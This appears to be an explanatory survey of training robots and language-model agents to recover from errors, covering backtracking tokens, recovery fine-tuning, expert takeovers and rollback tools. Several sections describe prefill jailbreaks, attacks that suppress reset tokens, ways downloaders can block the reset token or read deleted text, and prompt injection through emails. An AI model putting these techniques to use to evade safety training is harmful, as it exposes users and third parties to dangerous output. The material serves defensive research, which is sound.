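A robot trained on many recoveries might make more mistakes. With behaviour cloning, the policy may learn to miss a grasp and then recover, copying both from the demonstrations. Dropping or labelling the mistake reduces this risk, but the policy may still learn to move back at the wrong time, because an arm about to insert a hanger looks much like one about to miss.

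Reinforcement learning can reward carelessness. Suppose a careful grasp takes 100 steps and never slips, while a quick one takes 60 and slips 20% of the time. If a slip ruins the attempt and a failure counts as 1,000 extra steps, the quick grasp averages 60 + 200 = 260 steps, so the careful one is better. Once the robot can fix any slip in 50 steps, the quick grasp averages only 70. It is then the better choice if slips only waste time, but not if they sometimes chip the cup. A builder can avoid rewarding such carelessness by counting an attempt as a failure whenever something gets damaged, even if the robot finishes the task. In the π\*0.6 espresso tests, for example, spilling the coffee counted as a failure.

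A separate recovery policy doesn't remove the problem. Recovery RL trains its task policy only to maximize the task reward. If recovery takes little time, training does little to stop the task policy from proposing risky actions, and it may be dangerous to run without the recovery policy.

The evidence on whether this happens is indirect. Hu and colleagues counted recoveries in successful attempts and found that policies with higher success rates recovered more often. In simulation, their successful attempts also took longer than those of policies trained in other ways. These results could mean that the robot now rescues attempts that would once have failed, or that it makes more mistakes and then fixes them. The π\*0.6 results are more reassuring, because the robots became faster as well as more reliable, and in the shirt test the robot learned to avoid the wrong fold. But π\*0.6 uses a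 reward that penalizes wasted time, and ordinary behaviour cloning has no such penalty. Recova provides little evidence either way, since its task policy never trains on recovery demonstrations.

A builder can check for carelessness by counting first mistakes separately from final successes. Suppose one policy slips in 20 of 100 attempts and recovers from 5, while another slips in 40 and recovers from 30. The second succeeds 90 times to the first's 85 but slips twice as often. It is probably the better policy for folding towels but not for carrying glasses, which can break when the robot slips.

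## Teaching language models to turn back during a harmful answer

A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still finish a dangerous answer once it has begun one. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. An answer that begins with "Step 1" is therefore most likely to continue with the rest of the instructions, just as one that begins with "I cannot" is most likely to continue as a refusal.

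### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had mainly changed how models begin their answers. They compared versions of Llama-2, an older Meta model, from before and after safety training on the same harmful answers. They measured the KL divergence at each token, which is zero when two models predict the next token identically and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

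The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 dangerous requests. Forcing its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than a few opening words.

Let x be the request, h a harmful answer and h₁ its first token. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. For example, if the model writes that token with probability 0.001 and then the rest of the answer with probability 0.5, it produces the whole answer once in 2,000 attempts. But if someone else supplies the first token, the model still writes the rest half the time.

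Supplying the opening of a model's output is called prefilling. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do it, and some companies have offered it as a way to control an answer's format. When prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. A harmful opening can also occur without an attacker, because models usually pick tokens partly at random.

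Like the driver who never left the lane, the model has no examples of recovery to learn from, because people who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers doesn't help much, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening for the training to penalize.

The weakness was still present in 2026. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models that anyone can download and found all of them vulnerable, with larger models generally no safer. In October, *ShallowDefend* (2026) described current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens. It proposes training the model to write an explicit safety assessment and decision before it answers.

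### Examples that begin badly

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add the missing examples. Each one has three parts:

| Part of the example | Text | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A request for dangerous instructions | No |
| Supplied opening | "Step 1: Gather" | No |
| Continuation | "I cannot fulfill your request." | Yes |

The switch is abrupt, and no human writer would produce it naturally. As with robot corrections, training copies only the recovery.

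If r is the refusal and h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, training minimizes

α · average of −log π(r | x, h≤k) + (1 − α) · average of −log π(y′ | x′).

The first term makes the refusal more likely after a harmful start. In half the cases k is zero, so the model is also trained to refuse from the first word, and in the other half k is between 1 and 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′ to keep its ordinary behaviour from changing. The researchers set α to 0.2.

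With only 256 harmful requests prepared in this way, the success rate of five-token prefills fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the rate for 40-token prefills fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against a reference model in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Protection against other attacks improved less evenly. An automated search for text that triggers harmful answers still succeeded 19.0% of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6%. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not sufficient.

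Models already have some of the information they need to turn back, which may help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful answers become easier to detect in a model's internal activity as they get longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measured the activity there. Recovery training may therefore depend less on teaching a model to recognize harm than on getting it to stop when the signal appears.

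### A token that takes the answer back

A late refusal leaves the harmful opening in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special reset token that tells the surrounding software to delete it. Their method works like this:

1. The researchers collect requests that each have a safe and an unsafe answer. A classifier checks openings of the unsafe answer, cut at random points, until it finds one that is already unsafe.
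2. In the supervised stage, the model learns to follow that opening with the reset token and the safe answer. It also practises giving the safe answer from the start.
3. In the preference stage, the model learns from pairs of answers. An answer that starts badly, resets and becomes safe ranks above one that carries on. A safe answer ranks above one that starts safely, resets for no reason and becomes unsafe.
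4. When the model is in use, software deletes everything up to and including the reset token. The deleted text stays in the model's input while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

Both answers in a preference pair share an opening, so this stage teaches the model what to do next without directly making a bad opening more likely.

After the supervised stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the test requests, compared with 49.9% after the preference stage. The paper's abstract reports that unsafe answers fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, but its results table gives a starting figure of 5.2% for the same model after both stages of ordinary training. The 6.1% is probably a slip, since it is the figure for a smaller model, Gemma, after reset training. Starting from 5.2%, unsafe answers fell from about 54 to 15 over 1,033 requests, which is still a large improvement.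 But these are 2024 models, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much a current model would benefit from the same training.

### Going back part of the way

A full reset is wasteful when a useful report has one offensive sentence on its third page. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the faulty passage. For example, in an answer about leadership, a model might write "He is smart and confident", as though every leader were a man. It then writes a backtrack token, copies the faulty sentence, adds a replace token and the corrected sentence, "They are smart and confident", and continues the answer. Separate tokens for different kinds of violation let an operator adjust each safeguard, so a medical researcher could relax the one on medical information.

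The team tested this on 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned harmful. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary training, 45% with a full reset and 9% with BSAFE. The test closely resembled BSAFE's training data, so the gap may be smaller on other tests. A partial correction makes sense only if the rest of the answer is worth keeping, which it isn't when the request is for a weapon.

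*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. Its model writes the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, so it doesn't have to copy the harmful passage. The paper also found that BSAFE's training data had damaged answer quality. In a direct comparison, a judge preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers only 28.2% of the time. The new data is made by inserting a violation into a good answer, so the correct continuation is already known. With this data, the figure was 49.4%.

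The model then practises on its own answers, and another language model acts as the critic that determines the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and doesn't backtrack | −1 |
| Backtracks when nothing was wrong | −0.5 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |

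On a set of harmful requests, this practice cut the share of harmful answers from 14–17% to 1–2%, depending on the model. But a clean answer and a well-corrected one earn the same reward, which again raises the worry about carelessness. When the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens in one model, harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 22% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without backtracking. The researchers suggest that their training also teaches models to avoid violations, but on this evidence the first drafts improved only a little. Giving corrected answers a reward slightly below +1 would be an easy change to test.

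### Learning to override bad reasoning

In models that reason before they answer, bad reasoning can carry over into the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed this with five related models. The safest model gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests, but to 35% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of the least safe model's reasoning.

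The training method RECAP, unrelated to the robot-training method of the same name, prefills some of the model's reasoning with deliberately flawed text. For a harmful request, the text comes from a model with weak safety training and leans towards helping. For a harmless request, it comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusing. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model has to override the supplied reasoning to earn it. Only the tokens after the supplied text are used to update the model.

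The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The first three rows give the percentage of answers that were safe, the fourth the percentage that were helpful, and the last the percentage that were correct.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
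| Disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics problems | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The improvement on disguised requests matters most, because the model was given no reasoning in that test. The fourth row shows why the overcautious examples are useful. Ordinary training made the model refuse more harmless requests, but training with flawed reasoning avoided that.

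When the researchers prefilled every safety example with flawed reasoning, the model didn't learn to start reasoning safely by itself, and it did worse than when they prefilled half. Prefilling with good reasoning was worse than not prefilling at all, because the model could earn the reward by following that reasoning.

Mistakes taken from other sources may differ from the ones a model makes itself. DAgger avoids this problem in robots by using data collected while the robot follows its own policy. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for reasoning. During training, a separate safety model checks the reasoning token by token. When the reasoning turns unsafe, the software cuts it at that point and saves the opening. The model later continues from that opening and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. New openings replace the oldest ones, so the training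 data keeps up with the model's current mistakes.

On disguised harmful requests, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 82.8% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 80.2% after training with flawed reasoning borrowed from elsewhere, and 95.1% after *Self-ReSET*, which trains a model on its own mistakes. For an older Llama-based model the figures were 87.8%, 93.0% and 94.6%, so training on its own mistakes added much less. When the supplied reasoning moved towards harm by small steps that each looked reasonable, the two models tested with *Self-ReSET* recovered only 23.5% and 37% of the time, though no other method exceeded 10.5%. All of these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much the largest current models would gain.

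### Needless resets and text already on screen

Zhang and Chi's team found that their model sometimes reset after a safe opening. It reset on about half of the harmful test requests, although the ordinarily trained model gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. On these requests, resets delayed the first useful token by one second on average and cut useful output per second by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety, but making it much less likely doubled the rate of unsafe answers. The model almost never reset on ordinary requests.

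A harder problem is that many services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so readers can see harmful text before the model deletes it. Sel and Keshava's team propose holding back a small buffer of text so that software can correct it before display. The buffer has to be at least as long as the passage the model will delete. If it holds 50 tokens and the model deletes 80, the reader has already seen 30 of them. At 25 tokens a second, roughly the speed their figures imply, a 100-token buffer delays the start of every answer, including harmless ones, by four seconds. A full reset can come at any point, so complete protection means withholding the whole answer until it is finished.

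Reasoning models have the same weakness if users can see the reasoning. Struppek and colleagues found that such models often refused only after writing detailed harmful material in their reasoning. Peng and colleagues' method and *Self-ReSET* both reward a safe final answer, so neither reward directly penalizes harmful material in the reasoning before it. Developers who use either method should hide the reasoning or check it separately.

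### Attempts to suppress the reset

An attacker who knows about the reset token can try to stop the model from producing it. Zhang and Chi's team built such an attack, which searches for added text that draws out a harmful answer and makes a reset unlikely. It succeeded 21.0% of the time against Llama-3-8B with reset training and 73.0% without. The team argues that suppressing resets is difficult because the attacker has to prevent one at every token. For instance, if the model had an independent 2% chance of resetting at each token, it would reset at least once in 200 tokens about 98% of the time. By the same calculation, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token would interrupt 18% of safe 200-token answers.

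Sel and Keshava's team tried a similar attack on their 2026 method. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, no more often than the version that ignored backtracking.

Long, manipulative prompts succeeded against the 2024 model 37.0% of the time, more often than the suppression attack. Even without an attack, 16% of requests produced at least one unsafe answer when asked ten times, down from 66% without reset training. Zhang and Chi's team concluded that all their models were still far from adequately protected.

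Their tests also assume that the attacker can't ban the reset token directly. That assumption is reasonable when a company runs the model on its own servers. But someone who downloads the model controls the software around it, and can block the token or read the text the software was supposed to delete. Training the model to refuse after a bad start, as Qi and colleagues did, doesn't depend on that software, although further training on harmful examples can still weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

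### Deleted words and completed actions

For an agent, the largest limitation is that deleting text doesn't undo actions already taken. If the office agent resets halfway through writing a payment instruction, it recovers completely because no money has moved. But if the harness has already carried out the instruction, the supplier still has the money after the reset.

If an agent deletes the text recording a payment it has made, it may pay again or report that it paid nothing. A builder who gives an agent a reset token should therefore let it delete only text that the harness hasn't acted on, and should keep every completed tool call in the transcript. A late refusal also leaves earlier actions in place. If an agent shares half of a confidential folder and then declines to continue, that half remains exposed. The agent still has to withdraw access, which takes a new action and permission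 to perform it.

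## Training tool-using language models to repair their errors

Suppose a customer called Maria Lopez, account 4172, asks to change her delivery address. A support agent searches the database, finds two customers with that name and changes the address on the wrong account, 4127. To recover, the agent has to notice the mismatch, restore the old address on 4127, update 4172 and report what happened.

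As with robots, one way to get examples of this is to let the agent make its mistake and have a better agent take over. The resulting training example might look like this:

| Part of the history | Content | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | New address for Maria Lopez, account 4172 | No |
| Agent's search | Looks up the name | No |
| Search result | Accounts 4127 and 4172, with their current addresses | No |
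| Agent's edit | Puts the new address on 4127 | No |
| Tool's reply | Confirms the change to 4127 | No |
| Correction | Notes that 4127 is the wrong account and restores its old address | Yes |
| Tool's reply | Confirms the restored address | No |
| Continuation | Edits 4172, checks both accounts and reports the slip | Yes |

The model reads everything that comes before the text it has to write, but the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, counts only the "Yes" rows:

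loss = −Σ log π(token | everything before it), summed over tokens in the "Yes" rows.

Engineers use the term "masking" for leaving out the other rows. The wrong edit has to stay in the history because the correction makes no sense without it, but training the model to copy that edit would teach it to pick the wrong account. Masking also excludes the search, even though the search was fine, just as HG-DAgger discards a robot's good movements along with its bad ones.

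### Scoring what the student wrote

On-policy distillation uses a stronger language model, the teacher, to mark what a weaker one, the student, has written. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes it in four steps:

1. The student attempts the task by itself.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
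3. Each token earns the reward log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

Suppose the student writes "4127" with probability 0.8, while the teacher would have written it with probability 0.02. Treating the number as one token, the reward is log(0.02/0.8), or about −3.7. Rewarding each token this way gives the student much more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, which might give a single score for the whole attempt. It can also take much less compute. A Qwen3 model scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU hours of this training, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

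Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration, and both methods train the learner in situations that it gets itself into. They differ in what the teacher contributes:

| | DAgger | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts during the attempt | The learner, with the expert sometimes acting in early rounds | The student |
| What the teacher supplies | The action it would have taken | A score for each token the student wrote |
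| What training changes | The learner copies the teacher's action | The student's own tokens become more or less likely |
| What the teacher has to reveal | Its actions | Its token probabilities, which many commercial models keep hidden |

This method is limited as a way to teach recovery because the teacher scores only what the student tries. The teacher may also fail to penalize a mistake that follows naturally from an earlier one. In one example, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the phrases that began this line of thought but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable by then. Similarly, it might penalize the support agent for choosing 4127 but not for reporting that the update was complete.

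*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible reasoning patterns and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student.

### Showing the student a way back

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, measured how far on-policy distillation helps after a mistake. They used ALFWorld, a household simulation in text, where an agent might have to find an egg and heat it. The simulator can calculate L(s), the fewest turns needed to finish the task from state s. A pivotal mistake is an action that makes this number larger:

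L(sₜ₊₁) > L(sₜ),

with L infinite if the task has become impossible. Of 262 failed attempts by three Qwen3 models, 155 contained such a mistake, typically within the first 8 to 12 of 30 turns.

The researchers then replayed 72 of these failures, all from the 8-billion-parameter model, and found that repairing the pivotal mistake helped about as much as preventing it. Without intervention, the model succeeded 8% of the time. Its success rate rose to 59% when they replaced the mistake with the right action, and to 58% when they left the mistake in place and supplied the right actions for the next two turns.

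On-policy distillation mostly failed to teach that repair. It reduced the share of tasks that failed from 79% to 56%, but failures involving a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% to 49%. The median probability of the original mistake dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001, yet the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every one of these points. At that rate, eight attempts would usually not include the right action, so there was nothing to reward. The teacher in this test was a copy of the student with extra information, and a stronger teacher might have done better.

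He and colleagues avoid the problem by having a larger model read the finished attempt, pick out likely mistakes and give a better action for each. The larger model also gives steps to take over the next turn or two if the mistake has already happened. The student receives the suggested action as a hint and writes its own reasoning leading to that action. Training then makes the student more likely to write that text without the hint.

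In one replay, the agent had picked up a tomato instead of an egg. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave, while the trained one set it aside and fetched the egg. Across the 72 mistakes, the trained model recovered about nine times as often as the untrained one and more than three times as often as the model trained by ordinary distillation.

Better recovery didn't always raise overall success by much. For a smaller student model, leaving out the recovery turns and training harder on prevention lowered success only from 73.7% to 72.5%. In a shopping simulation, though, adding recovery turns raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

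Other methods also treat some turns as more important than others. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies the teacher's signal selectively, *ATOD* (2026) weights turns unequally, and *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) has the teacher intervene during the attempt.

### Letting an expert take over

The customer-record example uses a simpler method, in which the expert takes control and the student later copies the expert's actions. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, tried it on agents that fix software bugs. The student starts work, and a stronger model replaces it at a random turn within the first 30. Nobody tells the stronger model that another model wrote the earlier steps. If the finished program passes its tests, the student is trained on the expert's steps, and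 its own steps are masked.

The table shows how many of 500 real bugs a 32-billion-parameter student then fixed.

| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Takeovers without masking | 31.8% |
| Takeovers without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

The advantage over demonstrations alone is 20 bugs, which is encouraging but not large. Masking mattered twice as much, since nearly all of the gain disappeared without it. However, masking made no difference in a 7-billion-parameter student. The researchers don't establish why, but masking is easy enough to be a sensible default.

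The last row shows the risk of judging training data by results. Some attempts passed the tests even though the agent had repeated one action three times in a row or read files more than 20 times in a row. Training on these attempts did harm, despite their making up less than 4% of the data for the larger model.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to DAgger in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. The teacher labels every turn, including those the student takes, so the student is never trained to copy its own mistakes. On the same 500 bugs, an 8-billion-parameter student trained this way fixed 29.8%, 3.6 percentage points more than with on-policy distillation. A student half that size gained 3.9 points. Letting the student start and the teacher finish worked better than demonstrations or reinforcement learning, but only about as well as distillation.

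Having a teacher label every turn or finish every task can be expensive. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) therefore limited each takeover to a few turns, again training only on the teacher's turns. In search-based question answering, the benefit levelled off after two or three teacher turns. In ALFWorld, five turns worked better than one. On command-line tasks, training on short takeovers beat training on the best set of full demonstrations, with 83% lower teacher cost.

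Short takeovers make sense because, after several good turns, the agent is back in situations that ordinary demonstrations already cover. But a takeover that ends after two turns might restore account 4127 without showing how to check both accounts and report the mistake. Developers who want the agent to learn to report its mistakes therefore need some longer examples.

### Turning safety failures into good runs

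A takeover needs a better agent, which may not exist. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) introduces FATE, a method in which the agent rewrites its own failures instead. FATE concentrates on failures in which the agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email, or carries out a harmful request from the user.

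1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and software checks pick out the failures.
2. The agent receives the task, its failed attempt and the results of the checks, and writes eight repaired attempts.
3. The software resets the environment, carries out each repair from the start and scores it on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal and valid use of tools.
4. Repairs below a minimum on any of the last three scores are out. So is any repair that another one matches on every score and beats on at least one.
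5. The agent trains on the best remaining repairs, with everything else masked. It then practises writing repairs by reinforcement learning on the same four scores.

Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward a travel note to a stranger. A repair that makes the agent refuse to open any email would leave it perfectly secure but useless. The minimum usefulness score for tasks like this is 0.6, which would rule that repair out. For harmful requests the minimum is only 0.2, so a proper refusal can pass.

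After two rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had changed as follows on new tasks:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the attacker's hidden instruction | 81.2% | 54.0% |
| Finished the user's task despite the attack | 13.2% | 39.2% |
| Carried out a harmful request | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| Refused a legitimate task | 10.4% | 8.2% |

The checks against needless refusal seem to work. When Yin and colleagues selected repairs for security alone, attacks succeeded about as often (55.2%), but the agent finished only 28.6% of its tasks when under attack.

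FATE's abstract reports a 33.5% cut in successful attacks "compared with strong baselines", but that figure matches the comparison with the original model. A simple filter on the tools the agent could use cut the attack success rate to 55.2%, almost as low as FATE's. FATE had a clearer advantage over the filter in the share of tasks completed, 39.2% against 31.2%. Even with FATE, the agent obeyed more than half of the hidden instructions, so it is still unsafe to leave alone with somebody's email.

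A more basic limitation for recovery is that each repair begins from the reset environment, so it shows what the agent should have done from the start. In the customer example, the accepted repair would edit account 4172 straight away, and the agent would get no practice at restoring account 4127. FATE uses data from past safety failures to prevent new ones. To teach clean-up, a builder would have to start the repairs from the damaged state and score how well the agent repaired the damage.

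### Synthesising recoveries on a desktop

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do start from the damaged state. Their agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The training method, RoTS, arranges many attempts at one task as a tree whose branches share their early steps.

On successful branches, the software finds steps where the agent often proposes a wrong action and restarts from them to discover new mistakes. On failed branches, a model compares the attempt with neighbouring attempts, finds where it went wrong and writes advice. Another agent then continues from the error with that advice. Each task gets four initial attempts and 64 such continuations.

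Whole attempts still contain both good and bad steps, so other models pick out the correct steps. Training masks everything before the chosen step.

The source of the mistakes in the training data made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary human recordings recovered from 10.4% of errors. Replacing a tenth of the data with examples of people correcting their own mistakes raised this only to 11.5%, while using agents' mistakes instead raised it to 19.5%. People's mistakes seem less useful because they are often slips that show up at once, while an agent's misunderstanding may go unnoticed for several steps. The agents' mistakes came from three other agents rather than the trained model, so mistakes similar to the model's own may be enough.

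On a general set of desktop tasks, success was highest, at 21.4%, when the agent reconsidered its work in 10% of the training examples. Raising the share to 30% lowered success to 14.8%, below the rate with no such examples.

Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval to test recovery. Its 1,216 cases come from real agents' failures. Experts found the first serious mistake in each attempt and fixed any unrelated ones before it. The test replays the attempt to a chosen depth, up to five steps past the mistake, and then the agent being tested takes over. It measures whether the agent immediately notices the error and whether it finishes the task.

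| Agent | Notices the error | Success at depth 0 | Success at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi, a model that finds where to click | 34.6% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 33.2% |

The paper describes depth 0 inconsistently, once as the state just before the mistake and once as just after it. Either way, success drops as the agent inherits more of the bad run, and it drops least for the RoTS model. The two GPT-5.1 rows show that noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities. But GPT-5.1 alone was already much worse at depth 0, so most of the gap probably comes from generally inaccurate clicking.

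### Ranking actions by what happens next

The support agent could restore 4127 first or edit 4172 first, and an observer may not know which is better. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, published in October 2026, settle such questions by trying both. They work with agents that operate a simulated Android phone:

1. Software restores the phone to one of 100 checkpoints. In 72 the agent has just made its first error, and the other 28 are error-free controls.
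2. Five agents propose next actions.
3. The software carries out each proposal, and a panel of twelve agents of varied ability continues from the result.
4. The two proposals with the most different numbers of successes form a pair, provided the difference is at least two.

A reward model should then give the better action the higher score. Two existing reward models got 90% and 92% of pairs right on an older test, in which the bad actions were made by artificially corrupting good ones. On AndroidFlux they got 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. The best single agent got 60% when judged by which action it was more likely to take.

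The test itself may explain some of those low scores. If two actions were equally good and every agent had an even chance of finishing after either, the actions' success counts would still differ by two or more about 54% of the time. The real panel is less random, since strong agents usually succeed and weak ones usually fail. Still, some pairs probably have no better action, and those pairs bring every scorer's result closer to 50%.

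Lim and colleagues also suggest combining agents, because at least one of five agents was correct on 82 of the 100 pairs. This is weak support, since if five agents guessed independently at random, at least one would be correct on 97% of pairs on average.

A separate dataset of about 8,500 situations is meant for training. The researchers used it to train a small model, with an existing reward model scoring the proposed actions.

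| Training data | Success from a clean start | Success after an error |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Older, general data only | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| States just after an error only | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 40% general, 35% just after an error, 25% just before it | 27.7% | 26.2% |

The researchers conclude that training only on error states damages ordinary performance, but the percentages correspond to 65 test cases, so the fall from 20.0% to 18.5% is a single case. The gain after an error, from 14 cases to 20, is larger but still small. The main support for mixing in ordinary work comes from the much larger RoTS experiments, which agree with this advice.

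Recovery training may be most useful for late mistakes. When an error came within the first three steps, returning the agent to the point just before the error raised success by 8.8 points, while a good next action was no better than a bad one. When the error came at the seventh step or later, returning the agent raised success by 3.4 points and a good next action raised it by 5.9.

### Repair or a habit of apologising

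If an agent edits the wrong account, apologises and then stops, account 4127 still has the wrong address. Training on many corrections could easily teach an agent to do this, because the apology is much the same in every example, while the repair depends on the details of the case.

The evidence so far suggests that these methods teach agents to fix their errors, not only to apologize for them. The recovery gains in ALFWorld, on desktops and on phones were all measured by whether the agent finished the task. Naming the right action also seems to help more than urging the agent to reflect. When He and colleagues replaced their specific hints with a general prompt to reflect, average success fell only from 73.7% to 71.9%, but success fell sharply on tasks that involved two objects.

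Writing more about a problem can make a model less likely to fix it. At the AndroidFlux error checkpoints, written reasoning lowered the success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B from 30.0% to 17.5% but raised that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 27.5% to 45.0%. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to training specifically in reasoning about screens. Bu and colleagues found that their agent sometimes wasted steps on needless reflection.

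An agent can finish the task without repairing the damage. If a test checks only account 4172, the agent can pass while leaving 4127 wrong, and training on that test will reward this. The test has to check both accounts. The training data should also include correct edits followed by ordinary work, or the agent may learn to reverse changes that were fine.

It is much less clear whether the skill carries over to new tools. The bug-fixing agents faced new bugs but used the tools they had trained on, and the RoTS tasks were new but ran on the same desktop systems. After training, the FATE model judged recordings of unfamiliar agents with 77.8% accuracy, but that test did not require it to act.

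Some recovery skills should transfer to tools that weren't used in training. Comparing a tool's output with the original request works in a customer database, a calendar or a bank. Methods for reversing an action transfer less easily, because one database keeps old addresses and another overwrites them. A developer can test what transfers by leaving one tool out of training, then starting the agent just after a mistake with that tool. If the agent detects the mistake but tries an undo command that doesn't exist, it needs instructions for the tool more than further examples of detecting mistakes.

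## Giving agents the means to undo their actions

The support agent that edited the wrong customer record could restore the old address because it had seen that address in its search results. If it had overwritten an address it had never seen, it would have had nothing to restore, however well it had learned to notice mistakes. Much of an agent's ability to recover depends on what its builder sets up before the run.

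### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can resume, and a rollback returns the run to it. A language-model agent has two things to save: its environment, such as the files it is working on, and its own transcript. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save both before every decision the model makes:

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ),

where c is the transcript and s is the state of the files. Rewinding is one of the agent's tools:

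1. The agent decides that it is stuck and calls the rewind tool.
2. The software lists the checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each one.
3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned.
4. The software restores the files and the transcript to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately malformed for testing. Because of a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote those six with valid images. An agent that continued after this made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it failed to meet all the requirements in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and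 finished the task.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. They also removed the method's parts one at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Files restored, transcript left as it was | 65.9% |
| Transcript restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |

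The last version did worse than never rewinding. Its agent worked from a transcript that did not show the damage, although the files still contained it.

MettleBench probably favours rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. The agent also gets a report from a checking program of which requirement it has failed, and an agent in everyday use rarely gets such a clear sign that it should go back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a more direct test on 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 15, compared with four for carrying on.

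### Keeping the lesson

A note that an agent keeps through a rollback can be wrong about the restored world. Suppose an agent in a household simulation finds a key in a cabinet, picks it up and later gets stuck. After a rollback to the start, the key is back in the cabinet. A note of where the key was found is still useful, but a note that the agent is holding it is now false.

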